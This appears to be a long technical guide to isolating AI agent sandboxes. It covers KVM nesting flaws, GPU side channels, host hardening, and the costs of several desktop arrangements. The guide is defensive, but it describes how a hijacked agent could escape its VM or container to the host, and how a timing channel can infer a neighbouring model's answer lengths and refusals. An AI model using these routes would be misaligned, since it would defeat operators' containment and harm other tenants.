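Even when each workload has its own GPU, a narrower channel remains through main memory. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which a spy uses its GPU to read its own buffer in main memory and times each read. When a neighbour's GPU writes to many different pages, its data and the IOMMU's table lookups compete with the spy's reads. In one test, this slowed them by a median of 80 nanoseconds.

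The length of the slowdown shows how long a neighbouring language model took to answer. Estimated and actual answer lengths had a rank correlation of 0.99, where 1 means the estimates were in perfect order. If a model's refusals were shorter than its answers, the spy could also tell whether it had refused a request, with balanced accuracy of up to 95.5%. Cooperating programs could send 20 bits per second, enough to pass a 256-bit key in 13 seconds.

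The attack failed on about a third of newly started victim processes. It also needs a steady flow of data from the victim's GPU to main memory, which happens when a model doesn't fit in the GPU's memory. A production serving system with short bursts of traffic didn't leak measurably.

Turning off the IOMMU removed the signal, but the host needs its protection. A safer defence is to put the workloads on different memory controllers, for example by using GPUs attached to different processor sockets. With the workloads separated this way, the neighbour changed the spy's timings by less than a nanosecond.

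### Profiling counters and leftover memory

GPUs have performance counters, which record events such as cache misses and memory traffic to help programmers find out why their code is slow. A spy could use them to observe a neighbour more directly than by timing its own reads. On the machines that Song and colleagues used, only administrators could access the counters by default, but the attack worked without them.

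gVisor likewise puts GPU profiling behind a permission of its own. An agent that multiplies matrices doesn't need the counters, but one that optimises GPU code may. The operator can give that agent a whole card, or a MIG partition, since MIG divides the counters between partitions.

Leftover data is a simpler risk. When a program releases GPU memory, its data may still be there when another program receives that memory. Nazaraliyev and colleagues cite work from 2014 on stealing web pages that a browser had drawn with a GPU. Before reusing a card for a different owner, an operator can fill its memory with a known pattern, run the normal clean-up, and check whether a new workload can find the pattern.

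### Paying for separation

A workload can avoid sharing a core at the same time as another workload without reserving the core permanently. Google Cloud says gVisor uses core scheduling, a Linux feature that lets a core's two threads run at the same time only if they belong to the same trusted group. Different sandboxes can still use the core in turn, so the kernel has to clear the predictor between them.

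Turning SMT off is simpler but wasteful. Google Cloud does this by default for sandbox machines with Intel processors but still charges for every virtual processor. On a machine with 16 virtual processors, the customer pays for 16 and can use only 8.

Separate GPUs cost much more, because seven small workloads that could share one A100 with MIG would need seven cards. That expense is reasonable if a neighbour handles customers' prompts or an unreleased model, and a separate server is better still for the most valuable secrets. The expense is hard to justify for fifty copies of one public benchmark, where an agent could learn little from its neighbours. Even there, MIG is better than time-sharing, because attacks such as GPUBreach can corrupt another program's results on the same card.

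Moving secrets off a shared host is often cheaper than separating the workloads. If the operator keeps cloud passwords, disk keys and customers' models on other machines, an attacker on the shared host has much less to steal.

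## Host settings that make a grant safer or less safe

Keeping secrets off a host limits what an attacker can take from it. The host's settings affect how easily the attacker gets in, and most of them take little effort to change.

| Setting | What it blocks | How to check it | What it costs or breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| KVM's `nested` parameter off | Guests' access to KVM's nesting code | `/sys/module/kvm_intel/parameters/nested` (or `kvm_amd`) reads 0 or N | Virtual machines and phone emulators inside guests |
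| Virtualisation hidden from one guest | The same, for that guest only | `/proc/cpuinfo` in the guest lists neither vmx nor svm | The same, for that guest only |
| /dev/kvm at mode 0660 | Users outside the kvm group | `stat -c '%a' /dev/kvm` and `getfacl /dev/kvm` | KVM for ordinary users who aren't in the group |
| Fixed kernel | Published kernel flaws, including KVM's | The package changelog names the flaw, and `uname -r` shows that kernel running | Usually a restart |
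| Fixed GPU driver and Container Toolkit | Published flaws in each | `nvidia-smi` and `nvidia-ctk --version` | A pause in GPU work, and sometimes a gVisor update |
| IOMMU translation on | The card's access to memory the host hasn't mapped for it | The `type` file of the GPU's group in `/sys/kernel/iommu_groups` doesn't read "identity" | Some speed |
| GPU error correction on | Most attacks that flip bits in GPU memory | `nvidia-smi -q -d ECC` shows the current mode as enabled | 6.25% of memory and 3–10% of speed on an RTX A6000 |
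| SELinux or AppArmor enforcing | Access to devices outside the policy | `getenforce` or `aa-status` | Device grants that have no matching rule |

### The nested parameter at each level

KVM's `nested` parameter has been on by default for Intel and AMD processors since Linux 4.20, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Running nested guests with KVM*, though a distribution can override it. Red Hat says the parameter is off in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7, which uses an older kernel.

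On a physical server, a container with /dev/kvm can still start virtual machines when the nesting parameter is off. These are ordinary guests, which the processor supports directly, and they lose only the ability to start guests of their own. A phone emulator, for example, runs as before. Turning the parameter off also prevents the workload from reaching the nesting code behind Januscape and Zapscape.

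For a rented cloud machine, the parameter is set in two kernels. The provider's copy, in the physical server's kernel, must be on for the rented machine to have virtualisation features and a working /dev/kvm. The customer's copy, in the rented machine's own kernel, controls whether guests started on that machine can start guests of their own.

| Where nesting is off | Can a container with /dev/kvm still start virtual machines? | What this protects |
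|---|---|---|
| Physical server, with the container directly on it | Yes | The server's kernel, from guests the container starts |
| Physical server, with the container in a virtual machine | No | The server's kernel, from that virtual machine |
| Inside that virtual machine | Yes, if the server allows nesting | The virtual machine's kernel, from guests the container starts |

EGI gives the same advice for a virtual machine that has to run others, such as one for automated software tests. It recommends treating that machine as a host and turning nesting off inside it. This doesn't protect the physical server's kernel, which only the provider can patch.

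EGI suggests blocking the KVM modules inside any virtual machine that never needs KVM. This stops an ordinary user in that machine from becoming root through KVM, but it doesn't restrain someone who is already root and can load other kernel code.

### Turning nesting off and checking the result

Changing the parameter interrupts every guest on the host, because an administrator has to unload the KVM module first and can't do that while any virtual machine is running. EGI and Ubuntu's advisory both instruct administrators to stop every guest, reload the module and start the guests again. VirtFusion's *Januscape (CVE-2026-53359)* recommends restarting the whole host as the more reliable method.

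The change can also fail without an error message. modprobe reads its configuration files in alphabetical order and uses the last value it finds. VirtFusion says some of its customers' hosts have a file called kvm.conf that turns nesting on. Red Hat's suggested file name for turning it off begins with "cve", so kvm.conf would be read later and override it on those hosts. A value on the kernel's boot command line overrides all of these files.

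Some installations of Talos, a Linux distribution built for Kubernetes, silently ignore boot arguments in the machine's configuration, according to *Security Advisory — CVE-2026-53359 ("Januscape")* from Cozystack, a project that builds cloud platforms on Talos. For these arguments to take effect, the operator has to change a second option and run the installer again.

The reliable check is therefore to read the value in /sys after the module has reloaded. A missing file means only that the module isn't loaded yet.

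Administrators should also check that the `ept` parameter in the same directory reads Y on Intel hosts; AMD's equivalent is `npt`. Roy notes that if the host has turned off the processor's second-level page tables, KVM uses its shadow code for every guest, so a guest could exploit the March 2026 flaw without nesting. Hardly anyone turns these tables off on purpose, but they may still be off on a host set up years ago to debug a problem.

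Cozystack says that turning nested virtualization off "removes the attack surface entirely", while VirtFusion says it makes exploitation less likely but doesn't remove the vulnerability. Both claims are defensible for Januscape, because with nesting off the faulty code stays in the kernel but a guest on a normally configured host can't reach it. Neither claim applies to all KVM vulnerabilities, since ITScape affected Arm hosts without nesting.

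Cozystack also told operators in July that they could keep nesting off after patching, as a precaution. Those who did were already protected when Zapscape became public a month later. That is a good argument for leaving nesting off permanently on any host whose guests don't need it.

### Hiding virtualisation from one guest

A virtual machine monitor can omit the virtualisation feature, called vmx on Intel and svm on AMD, from the processor features it presents to a guest. QEMU lets whoever starts a virtual machine add or remove individual features. KVM won't run virtualisation instructions for a guest that has neither vmx nor svm, so the host's `nested` parameter can stay on for other guests that need it.

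The processor model also affects whether a guest can use nested virtualization. QEMU's default model doesn't include vmx, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Nested VMX*, but the common option `-cpu host` passes on whatever features the host has. Two guests on the same server can therefore differ in their support for nesting even if nobody chose that.

When the CPU features offered to guests change, existing guests keep their old ones for a while. *Configuring CPU features for virtual machines*, by the cloud software maker Virtuozzo, says that a change to a cluster's CPU features applies only to virtual machines created afterwards.

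Hiding vmx and svm from a guest stops it from exploiting Zapscape through nesting, according to a user of the discussion site Hacker News. Another user pointed out that this protects only against that one guest, not against people with access to the host's /dev/kvm. KVM has nesting on by default, although the first user said it was off.

Hiding virtualisation features doesn't restrict a workload that opens /dev/kvm. The monitor hides the features, and such a workload is its own monitor, so it can show its guest any feature that the host's KVM supports. An agent that escapes from its guest into QEMU can do the same by creating a second guest with the features visible. Hiding virtualisation is a good precaution for an agent confined to a guest, but for a container with the device node, only the `nested` parameter works.

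### Permissions on /dev/kvm

Sources disagree about how common the stricter mode, 0660, is. Zaidi's *Mitigating Januscape (CVE-2026-53359 and CVE-2026-46113) on Rocky Linux* says that most enterprise distributions use 0660 by default. Lukoshko's *Januscape and Bad Epoll* (2026) says that Red Hat Enterprise Linux and its derivatives use 0666. Lukoshko is probably right, since Rocky Linux is one of those derivatives and the CentOS rule also sets 0666. An administrator can check the mode on a particular host with one command.

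Ubuntu's advisory recommends checking the device node's access control list as well as its mode, because an entry in the list can give access to a user who isn't in the group. A manual change to the mode is lost when the system recreates the node, so a lasting change belongs in the rules that set up devices at start-up.

The local Januscape attack lets an ordinary user become root through /dev/kvm. On a server where agents run in containers with that device node, it is a more direct threat than the escape from a virtual machine. Lukoshko considers the local attack "a minor concern" beside the escape, which is a fair view for a cloud company, because its customers have no accounts on the host.

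Zaidi suggests restricting the file mode of `/dev/kvm` until the host is running a patched kernel, then restoring it if necessary. A sandbox host has little reason to restore it, because the operator can add a non-root agent that needs KVM to the kvm group. Root in a standard Docker container can ignore the mode whether or not it is restricted.

### Kernel versions and the response of July 2026

A fixed kernel removes a flaw instead of only limiting who can reach it, but administrators may have to wait weeks for one. Linux developers merged the fix for Januscape on 16 June 2026, and stable releases included it on 4 July, two days before Kim made the flaw public. Most servers, however, run a kernel built and tested by their distribution, and distributions released their fixed kernels over the next five weeks.

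AlmaLinux, a free derivative of Red Hat's system, offered patched kernels for testing almost immediately. Lukoshko says AlmaLinux's technical committee decided not to wait for Red Hat. CIQ, a company that supports Rocky Linux, released its own patched kernels between 8 and 15 July. Amazon Linux published most of its fixed kernels between 20 and 27 July, with two still pending.

Ubuntu took the longest to release a fix. On 11 July, Arnold listed all seven affected releases as awaiting one. VirtFusion still listed versions 22.04 and 24.04 as unfixed on 8 August. Ubuntu's *USN-8630-1* (2026) announced fixed kernels for 24.04 on 12 August, 37 days after disclosure, and the companion notice *USN-8630-2* lists Januscape among the flaws. Throughout that time, anyone could download Kim's program for crashing a host.

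EGI had told its research centres on 7 July to patch, apply a workaround or shut down the affected services by 15 July, or risk suspension. Ubuntu had no fixed kernel by that date, so turning nesting off was the practical way for centres to keep their Ubuntu hosts running.

The same thing happened in August. According to The Hacker News, all of Debian's supported stable releases were still vulnerable to Zapscape on the day it became public, although the fix had been in Linux for 16 days. Operators who grant /dev/kvm should therefore expect periods when a flaw is public but no packaged fix exists, and decide in advance what to switch off.

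Large providers avoided much of the delay. Google Cloud used live patching, which changes the code of a running host without restarting it. Smaller operators can sometimes do this too. Red Hat's *RHSA-2026:44007* supplies live patches for Januscape, but each package works on only one kernel version.

### Confirming that a kernel has the fix

The University of Michigan's *Januscape Linux flaw* advises checking the package's changelog for the fix instead of relying only on the version number from `uname -r`. The command is still needed to check which kernel the host is running, since a new kernel has no effect until the host runs it.

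VirtFusion adds that administrators should look for two identifiers, CVE-2026-53359 for Januscape and CVE-2026-46113 for a related flaw. Zaidi gives the second a severity score of only 5.8, partly because an attacker has to change the guest's page tables from outside the guest. A cloud customer normally can't do that, but a program with access to /dev/kvm can, because the guest's memory is part of the program's own memory. On a host that grants this access, the second flaw is as urgent to fix as the first.

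Where a host gets its updates can also matter. Debian's *CVE-2026-53359* page lists version 12's main archive as vulnerable and its security archive as fixed. A host that installs software only from the main archive could appear up to date and still have the flaw.

Kernel updates for GPU hosts need to be tested with the GPU driver on one machine first. The August update for Ubuntu 24.04 changed the kernel's internal interfaces, so administrators had to rebuild any third-party modules they had installed themselves, which often include NVIDIA's driver. If the rebuild fails, the host restarts with the patched kernel but no working GPU, which tempts people to go back to the old kernel.

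An up-to-date kernel also protects containers that have no device access. Bad Epoll, a flaw that AlmaLinux fixed in the same update, lets an ordinary user become root without using a device. The attack goes through epoll, a kernel feature that programs use to wait for events on many files.

### Finding out which guests use nesting

Before turning off nested virtualization, operators had to find out whose workloads would stop. The configuration doesn't show this, because many guests can use the feature but never do. VEXXHOST's *Detecting Nested Virtualization Usage on KVM Hosts After CVE-2026-53359* describes nestedvirt, a tool the cloud company released in July.

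KVM keeps a `nested_run` counter for each virtual machine and increases it whenever that machine runs a guest of its own. The tool reads these counters, finds the process behind each machine and, where it can, reports the machine's name and owner. A count above zero is strong evidence that turning nesting off could break something.

A count of zero is much weaker evidence, because the counter covers only the current virtual machine process and resets when someone restarts the machine, recreates it or moves it to another host. Suppose a team runs phone tests in a virtual machine every night and recreates the machine each morning. If an operator scans at noon, finds zero and turns nesting off, that night's tests will fail or fall back to slow software emulation. VEXXHOST recommends scanning repeatedly over a representative period and on every host the change will affect.

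A zero also doesn't show that a host is safe, because an attacker who takes over a guest that hasn't used nesting yet can start using it at any moment. The counter is useful for planning the disruption, but not for deciding which hosts to protect.

On a host for agents, the same counter can serve as an alarm. If the operator's tasks never need nesting, a nonzero count shows that a workload has tried it. The operator should find out why, especially if the process running the virtual machine isn't the usual monitor.

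Nesting can complicate patching. Operators often empty a host first by moving its running guests to other hosts. The Linux kernel documentation warns against doing this on AMD systems when a guest is running guests of its own. The result is undefined, and the moved guest shouldn't be considered stable or secure until it has restarted. The inner guests have to stop before the move, so their owners need notice.

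### GPU drivers, the IOMMU and error correction

On an NVIDIA host, the operator should check the versions of both the kernel driver and the Container Toolkit. Toolkit version 1.19.1 or later fixes the known set-up flaws. A driver newer than those GPUBreach exploited may still lack the checks those drivers were missing, so the operator should look for the fix in NVIDIA's security bulletins.

The IOMMU can be on without restricting the GPU. In Linux's identity mode, a device's addresses go to main memory unchanged. Administrators sometimes choose this mode for speed with the boot option `iommu=pt`. The firmware still reports the IOMMU as enabled and the kernel still lists its groups, but a card under the host's driver can reach all of memory. The `type` file for the GPU's group shows which mode applies. This check matters most for containers, because VFIO sets up its own translation when an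 operator passes a card to a guest.

NVIDIA's tool lists a current and a pending mode for error correction, and a change stays pending until the card resets or the machine restarts. If only the pending mode is "enabled", error correction is still off.

Any host that lets untrusted programs use an affected card should have both protections on, because researchers have found it easier to defeat either one alone than both together.

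### Security-module policy

An SELinux policy can control whether a process may access a device and which ioctl numbers it may send to that device. A policy for a known monitor could allow only the KVM commands that the monitor uses. Like seccomp, SELinux can't check the data that an ioctl's argument points to.

Administrators should check whether the host's security module is enforcing its policy and what exceptions that policy allows. On SELinux hosts, `getsebool container_use_devices` shows whether containers have general permission to use devices. If they do, the administrator can replace that permission with a rule that gives one program access to the one device it needs.

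These policies have little effect once the workload is allowed to use a faulty driver. Cozystack notes that KubeVirt's unprivileged containers, seccomp filters and SELinux rules don't stop Januscape, because every virtual machine has to use KVM. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-009 IPv6 Fragmentation Container Escape* (2026) describes another kernel flaw, in networking, that let a user in a container become root on the host despite SELinux. A good policy reduces the number of drivers a workload can attack, but the host still needs prompt kernel updates.

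### What surrounds the device

Since all these settings can fail, the operator should also limit what an attacker gains by taking over the host. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes a design for agents on Kubernetes that assumes an attacker already controls the agent. The paper reports no measurements, so it is useful mainly as a checklist. The design also assumes that the host kernel is trustworthy, which is a less safe assumption when the agent has access to a host device.

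Podala Narasimha's sandboxes hold no credentials. Separate tool servers hold them and check each request the agent makes. An operator who grants sandboxes access to host devices should also keep credentials off the host, because an attacker who controls its kernel can read the memory and files of everything on it. On Kubernetes, that includes the host's own cluster credential and the credentials of any other pods on it. Running sandboxes in a separate cluster makes the host's credential much less useful to an attacker.

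The same design blocks all network traffic by default. An agent may contact only the cluster's name server, a gateway that checks its requests, and usually one address for the language model. Sandboxes that run generated code normally have no outside access. But if the host's kernel enforces these rules, an attacker who takes over the kernel can remove them, whereas a firewall outside the host keeps working.

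If each customer or project has its own host, an escape exposes only that tenant's work. Separate hosts leave some capacity idle, but less if the operator runs several of a tenant's jobs on the same machine.

Podala Narasimha recommends a new sandbox for each session, because a persistent one can carry material between users. Keeping a few sandboxes ready reduces the wait. After a device grant, replacing the container isn't enough, because a successful attack would have changed the host underneath it. A rented machine is easy to delete and recreate from a clean image. A physical server takes longer to reinstall, and a GPU that a guest has controlled directly may keep changes to its firmware. So operators may reasonably rebuild servers on a schedule and whenever they suspect an attack.

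### Deciding on a request

An operator who receives a request for a device can work through these questions in order.

1. Can the task run without the device? A Linux desktop test may not need KVM, and an agent that only starts containers doesn't. If so, refuse the request.
2. Can a trusted program hold the device instead? For phone and desktop tasks, a monitor can open /dev/kvm while the agent works inside the guest. An agent that writes GPU code or develops a monitor has to use the device itself.
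3. Whose kernel provides the device, and who else depends on it? If it is a shared physical server, put the workload in a virtual machine first or give it a machine of its own.
4. Can the workload reach a known flaw that this host hasn't fixed? Install the fix before granting the device. If there isn't one, turn off the affected feature, and if the task needs that feature, postpone it.
5. What is the narrowest grant that works? Start with one device node and the default restrictions, with nesting off. Add vhost, NET_ADMIN or a graphics capability only after the task fails without it.
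6. If the workload took over the host anyway, what could it read and whom could it contact? Move credentials and other people's data off the machine before the task starts.
7. Who will restore the host afterwards, and who will act on the next advisory? If nobody can stop the guests and restart the machine within a few days, set an end date for the grant or use a provider that patches its own hosts.

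## One agent task under five arrangements

Suppose an agent must download a report in Chrome and put its figures in a LibreOffice spreadsheet. About a third of OSWorld's tasks combine several applications like this, according to Epoch AI. The agent works inside an Ubuntu virtual machine. A web page it visits could contain planted instructions, so assume an attacker becomes root in that machine.

How much further the attacker can get depends on how the operator runs the desktop. The five options are:

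- **Privileged container:** QEMU runs the desktop in a container started with `--privileged`, on a server that other workloads share.
- **KVM-only container:** the same server and QEMU, but the container is unprivileged and gets only /dev/kvm.
- **Rented machine:** the KVM-only container runs inside a cloud machine with nesting, which the operator deletes after the task.
- **Managed virtual machine:** a trusted service starts the desktop, and the agent's side never receives a device.
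- **Emulated desktop:** QEMU runs in an unprivileged container without KVM and imitates the processor in software.

| Arrangement | Who holds /dev/kvm | Flaws that lead to the physical server | What else is lost | Speed | Rough cost per desktop per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged container | QEMU, with every other host device | One in QEMU or one in KVM | All other workloads on the server | Near native | $0.23–2.10 |
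| KVM-only container | QEMU | One in KVM, or one in QEMU and one in the host's kernel | All other workloads on the server | Near native | $0.23–2.10 |
| Rented machine | QEMU, inside the rented machine | The same as for the KVM-only container, then one in the provider's hypervisor | At first, only what is on the rented machine | At least 10% slower, and sometimes far more | $0.90–3.70 |
| Managed virtual machine | The service's monitor | One in KVM, or one in the monitor and one in the host's kernel | Other virtual machines on the server | Near native | About $2.30, or less on the operator's own server |
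| Emulated desktop | Nobody | One in QEMU and one in the host's kernel | All other workloads on the server | Roughly 5–20 times slower for heavy computation | Several times the KVM-only cost |

### What the attacker meets in each one

The privileged container has no advantage over the KVM-only one. Both use the same /dev/kvm, so the desktop runs at the same speed. But an attacker who takes over QEMU in the privileged container can reach the host's disks without exploiting another flaw.

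In the KVM-only container, an attacker who takes over QEMU still has to find a flaw in the host's kernel. However, a flaw in KVM that the guest can trigger bypasses the container. OSWorld's start-up command is close to this arrangement but adds NET_ADMIN.

An attacker who breaks out of the desktop on a rented machine controls a computer that holds one task's files and will soon be deleted. To go further, they must attack the provider's hypervisor, unless the operator has left a password or key for the wider cloud account on the machine.

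OSWorld also supports the managed arrangement, in which Amazon starts each desktop as a separate cloud machine. The example machine type in OSWorld's instructions, t3.medium, isn't among the 18 that AWS's *Use nested virtualization to run hypervisors in Amazon EC2 instances* lists as supporting nesting. The agent therefore can't reach the nesting code, and Amazon is responsible for patching the hypervisor. But there is only one virtual machine boundary, so a single flaw like ITScape, which needs no nesting, could be enough to cross it.

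For a desktop task, the managed virtual machine is usually a better choice than the rented machine with nesting. An attacker must get through two hypervisors on the rented machine, but the operator has to maintain the inner one and the provider has to expose its riskiest code. The managed machine requires neither. The rented machine makes more sense when the agent has to start virtual machines itself, or when the operator's tools work only with Docker.

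Software emulation removes KVM from the attack surface, but QEMU's security documentation advises against relying on emulation for isolation, and the project doesn't treat bugs in it as security bugs. An attacker may therefore find it easier to escape an emulated machine than one that uses KVM, and would then be in an ordinary container on the shared server. An operator who has to use emulation for an untrusted agent should run it in an ordinary rented machine, which doesn't need to support nested virtualization.

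### What nesting and emulation cost in speed

One level of virtualisation slows programs only slightly. *Coding Agents in KVM* (Nagashima, 2026) cites one study in which a KVM guest compiled Linux at 95.9% of a physical machine's speed, and another that found a 6% overhead on parallel computing programs.

A second level of virtualization adds more overhead. Google Cloud warns that nested machines may lose 10% or more of their speed on computation, and possibly more on work that mostly reads and writes data. *ParaCell* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the slowdown to extra switches between the levels: two on each round trip to the inner guest's hypervisor, and four for a missing entry in the second-level page tables. It cites earlier measurements in which nesting cut the throughput of data-heavy programs by a factor of up to 4.3 and made containers take 114% longer to start.

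The ParaCell team's own tests suggest that memory settings account for much of virtual machines' slowdown on agent tasks. ParaCell is a container system that avoids hardware virtualisation. In a nested set-up, it finished a set of agent tasks in 24.8% less time than ordinary virtual machines that used 4 KB memory pages. When those machines used 2 MB pages, which cause fewer slow page faults, the difference was only 1%. However, the larger pages wasted memory, by an average of 23.3% in the team's recordings of a coding agent.

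Nesting has also become more reliable. *Revisiting Google Cloud Performance for KVM-based CI* (2026) describes tests for Cockpit, a tool for managing Linux servers, that start several virtual machines at once. In 2022 the tests took over two hours on Google's cloud and had 15 failures, compared with 35–45 minutes on a laptop. In February 2026 a smaller set of tests ran without trouble, taking 2 minutes 52 seconds on a recent cloud machine and 5 minutes 18 seconds on a 2020 laptop. The two computers are too different to tell from these times how much nesting slows the tests, but the results do show that nesting is now practical for such work.

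Emulation is much slower than the other arrangements. *A System-Level Dynamic Binary Translator using Automatically-Learned Translation Rules* (2024) found that programs in a standard processor benchmark ran 18.73 times slower on average under QEMU 6.1 than directly on the hardware. *Performance Exploration of Virtualization Systems* (2021) cites a study in which some heavy computations were up to five times slower. These numbers give only a rough range, because the slowdown depends on the program and on which processor QEMU emulates.

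An agent spends much of its time waiting for the language model, and a slow sandbox doesn't lengthen that wait. Wu and colleagues use an estimate that running tools takes about 40% of an agent's total time. If the sandbox makes the tools *s* times slower, the whole task takes 0.6 + 0.4*s* times as long:

| Case | Slowdown of the tools (*s*) | Whole task takes |
|---|---|---|
| Nesting, mostly computation | 1.1 | 1.04 times as long |
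| Nesting, worst cited case for data-heavy work | 4.3 | 2.3 times as long |
| Emulation, benchmark average | 18.73 | 8.1 times as long |

The 40% share comes from work with command-line tools, so it may differ for desktops. Even so, a nesting penalty of 10% would hardly be noticeable. An eightfold delay might be tolerable for a single overnight test, but it would distort the result, because an agent could fail by clicking before a slow window opened.

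### What a desktop costs per day

Sharing large servers makes desktops much cheaper. Qin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *OSGym*, ran OSWorld's desktops in Docker containers with /dev/kvm. Giving each of 128 desktops its own small server cost about $300 a day, or $2.30 per desktop. Putting 64 desktops on each large server cut the total to about $30 a day. Desktops rarely need the processor at the same moment, so a large server mainly needs extra memory, which costs less than extra processors.

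The price also depends on the server. In the same tests, a machine with 192 GB of memory held 36 desktops at $2.10 each per day, while the cheapest machine with 768 GB held 128 at $0.23 each. Disk space isn't a serious obstacle because the desktops share one 24 GB disk image and store only their own changes, which cuts disk use by 88%.

This saving carries a security risk, because an attacker who escapes from one desktop on the cheapest server can reach the other 127. Giving each customer a separate server limits that damage and keeps most of the saving.

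The Cockpit article estimates that renting an average of 20 machines costs about $2,200 a month, or roughly $3.70 per machine per day. One such machine ran four test guests at once, so the cost per guest could be as low as $0.90 a day. AWS doesn't charge extra for nesting.

Speed is another reason to pay for managed machines. *Introducing OSWorld-Verified*, from Xlang, the group behind the benchmark, reports that moving from local virtual machines and Docker to Amazon's cloud allowed 50 times as much parallel work and cut an evaluation from over ten hours to minutes. For anyone with a cloud budget, the safer arrangement was also more convenient.

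### Adding a GPU to the task

Suppose the agent also has to train a small model on the spreadsheet's data. The operator can pass a GPU through to the desktop's virtual machine, or let the agent send its code to a separate container that has one.

| GPU arrangement | Whose kernel runs NVIDIA's driver | What a flaw in the driver gives the attacker | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container with the ordinary driver | The host's | The host | Little or no speed |
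| gVisor with nvproxy | The host's | The host, if nvproxy forwards the harmful command | Little GPU speed, and a delay in some driver updates |
| Passthrough to the virtual machine | The guest's | The guest | A whole card, and host memory reserved for the guest |

The two container arrangements also weaken the desktop's isolation. The desktop runs in a virtual machine, which an attacker would otherwise have to break out of to reach the host. If the GPU container runs on the same server, the attacker can send it hostile code and attack the host's GPU driver from there. The operator should therefore run the GPU container on another machine. Of the two arrangements, gVisor is better because it protects most of the rest of the kernel with little overhead.

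Passthrough keeps the driver out of the host but gives the attacker direct control of a physical card. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes an experiment that confined agents to KVM virtual machines. Five of the 33 target machines had GPUs. The paper states that passthrough weakens the boundary and that cloud providers avoid it for untrusted workloads.

That statement is too broad. Crusoe's *Nested Virtualization*, from a company that rents out GPUs, explains how customers can pass a card through to a virtual machine inside their rented one, so the rented machine almost certainly has direct control of the card already. Gee writes in *FAQ* that Crusoe doesn't support QEMU for this purpose or MIG partitions in the inner machine. OSWorld's container would therefore need changes to run there, and several desktops couldn't share one card through MIG.

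If the operator can dedicate a card to guests, passthrough is the best choice for an untrusted agent. If several agents have to share the card, gVisor on a machine that does no other valuable work is a reasonable second choice.

### What real systems choose

Most services that run code for strangers start the virtual machine themselves. *Tide* (2026) reports that agent platforms such as Amazon's AgentCore and E2B give each agent its own microVM because one server runs agents from many customers.

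Many of these services also don't offer nesting to guests. iximiuz Labs' *Running VMs Inside Playground VMs (Nested Virtualization)* explains that its practice machines for learners run by default on Firecracker, which hides the processor's virtualisation features. A learner who needs nesting can switch a machine to Cloud Hypervisor, another monitor, which exposes them. The design is sensible because only people who ask for nesting get it. But the company calls the extra attack surface slight, which is hard to reconcile with Januscape and Zapscape.

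Fly.io, a hosting company that also uses Firecracker, decided against nested virtualization because of the security implications, according to a reply on the company's behalf in the forum thread *Nested virtualization on Fly.io*.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, avoids nesting in a different way. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes a test cluster in which microVMs run directly on physical servers, while containers run inside a large QEMU virtual machine. Both kinds of sandbox therefore have a virtual machine between the workload and the server, and neither needs a second hypervisor. DeepSeek's production system is separate from this cluster and may be arranged differently.

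gVisor's developers offer similar advice. In gVisor's guide, they recommend its KVM platform only on physical machines. Inside a virtual machine, they say, the default platform, systrap, is often faster and needs no virtualisation features. They advise against nesting in production because it is slow and has caused security problems. For an agent that only runs commands, gVisor on an ordinary rented machine provides two boundaries without nesting or /dev/kvm.

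Docker gives each coding agent root access in a microVM that has its own Docker service, so the agent can build and start containers without controlling the host. The agent never sees the credentials for AI services because a proxy on the host adds them to its requests.

The microVM doesn't protect everything that the user shares with the agent. By default, `sbx run` gives the agent write access to the current project directory. The agent could leave a Git hook there, which is a script that would run on the user's computer at the next commit. Docker warns that such hooks don't appear in Git's list of changes. This attack doesn't require a flaw in the hypervisor. Docker's clone mode prevents the attack by giving the agent a private copy of the project, although the agent can still read any passwords stored in the original.

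Nagashima's KVM-Agent, designed for small research groups, is stricter. It gives the agent root in a full Ubuntu virtual machine, without shared host directories, device passthrough or access to the host's Docker service. Nagashima keeps a shared clipboard because it helps with logging in, but acknowledges that it can expose what the user has copied. The virtual machine's firewall also offers limited protection, since an agent with root can turn it off. Four projects have used the system, but Nagashima hasn't yet measured its speed or tested it against a hostile agent.

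### The case for convenience

*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) surveyed 68 people who use AI coding agents. Only 26 (38%) ran their agents in a sandbox, and 35 (51%) had never done so. The survey was informal, and its respondents came from personal contacts and a university course, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere. Still, a third of the respondents worked in security, and one would expect such a group to use sandboxes more than most.

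The 33 current and former sandbox users complained most often about network connections, setting everything up from scratch and sharing files. Prasakis built SideKernel, a microVM sandbox for Macs, to remove these obstacles. It shares the current directory and forwards network ports automatically, and it copies the user's settings for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Some of these features carry risk. For example, Prasakis accepts that the agent could destroy anything in the shared directory.

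But easier tools may not be enough. Of the people who had never used a sandbox, 60% had never considered it, and about a quarter thought the benefit wasn't worth the effort. A default sandbox would probably reach more of that 60% than an optional one that was easier to use.

Researchers are also tempted to do without a virtual machine. *UI-CUBE* (2025), a test of agents on business software, uses plain containers because about 15 fit on a 16 GB server and each starts in under 20 seconds. The paper describes their isolation as sufficient because the tasks involve applications and not the operating system. This describes the tasks fairly, but the isolation has to withstand whatever else the agent could do. The argument is stronger for an agent that can only click in a browser than for one with a command line.

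*CUA-Lite* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for plain containers. It rebuilds OSWorld's desktop without a virtual machine, partly because shared and cloud hosts often don't offer KVM.

| | OSWorld's virtual machine | Plain container |
|---|---|---|
| Disk | 31 GB | 6.8 GB |
| Memory in use | 3.8 GB | 0.6 GB |
| Start-up time | 29.3 seconds | 21.3 seconds |
| Processor use when idle | 5.7% | 1.4% |

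Zhou and colleagues ran 13 models on 332 tasks in both versions. The scores differed by 2.7 percentage points on average and 5.0 at most, and the models ranked in almost the same order. A benchmark can therefore run without KVM and lose little accuracy.

Giving up the virtual machine also removes the boundary between the agent and the host's kernel, and the rebuilt desktops can give the agent a command line. But the operator can restore that boundary outside the container. An ordinary rented machine with 16 GB of memory could run several of these desktops without nested virtualization or access to host devices. For Linux desktop tasks, this may be the most convenient safe arrangement, as long as all the desktops on a machine belong to the same project.
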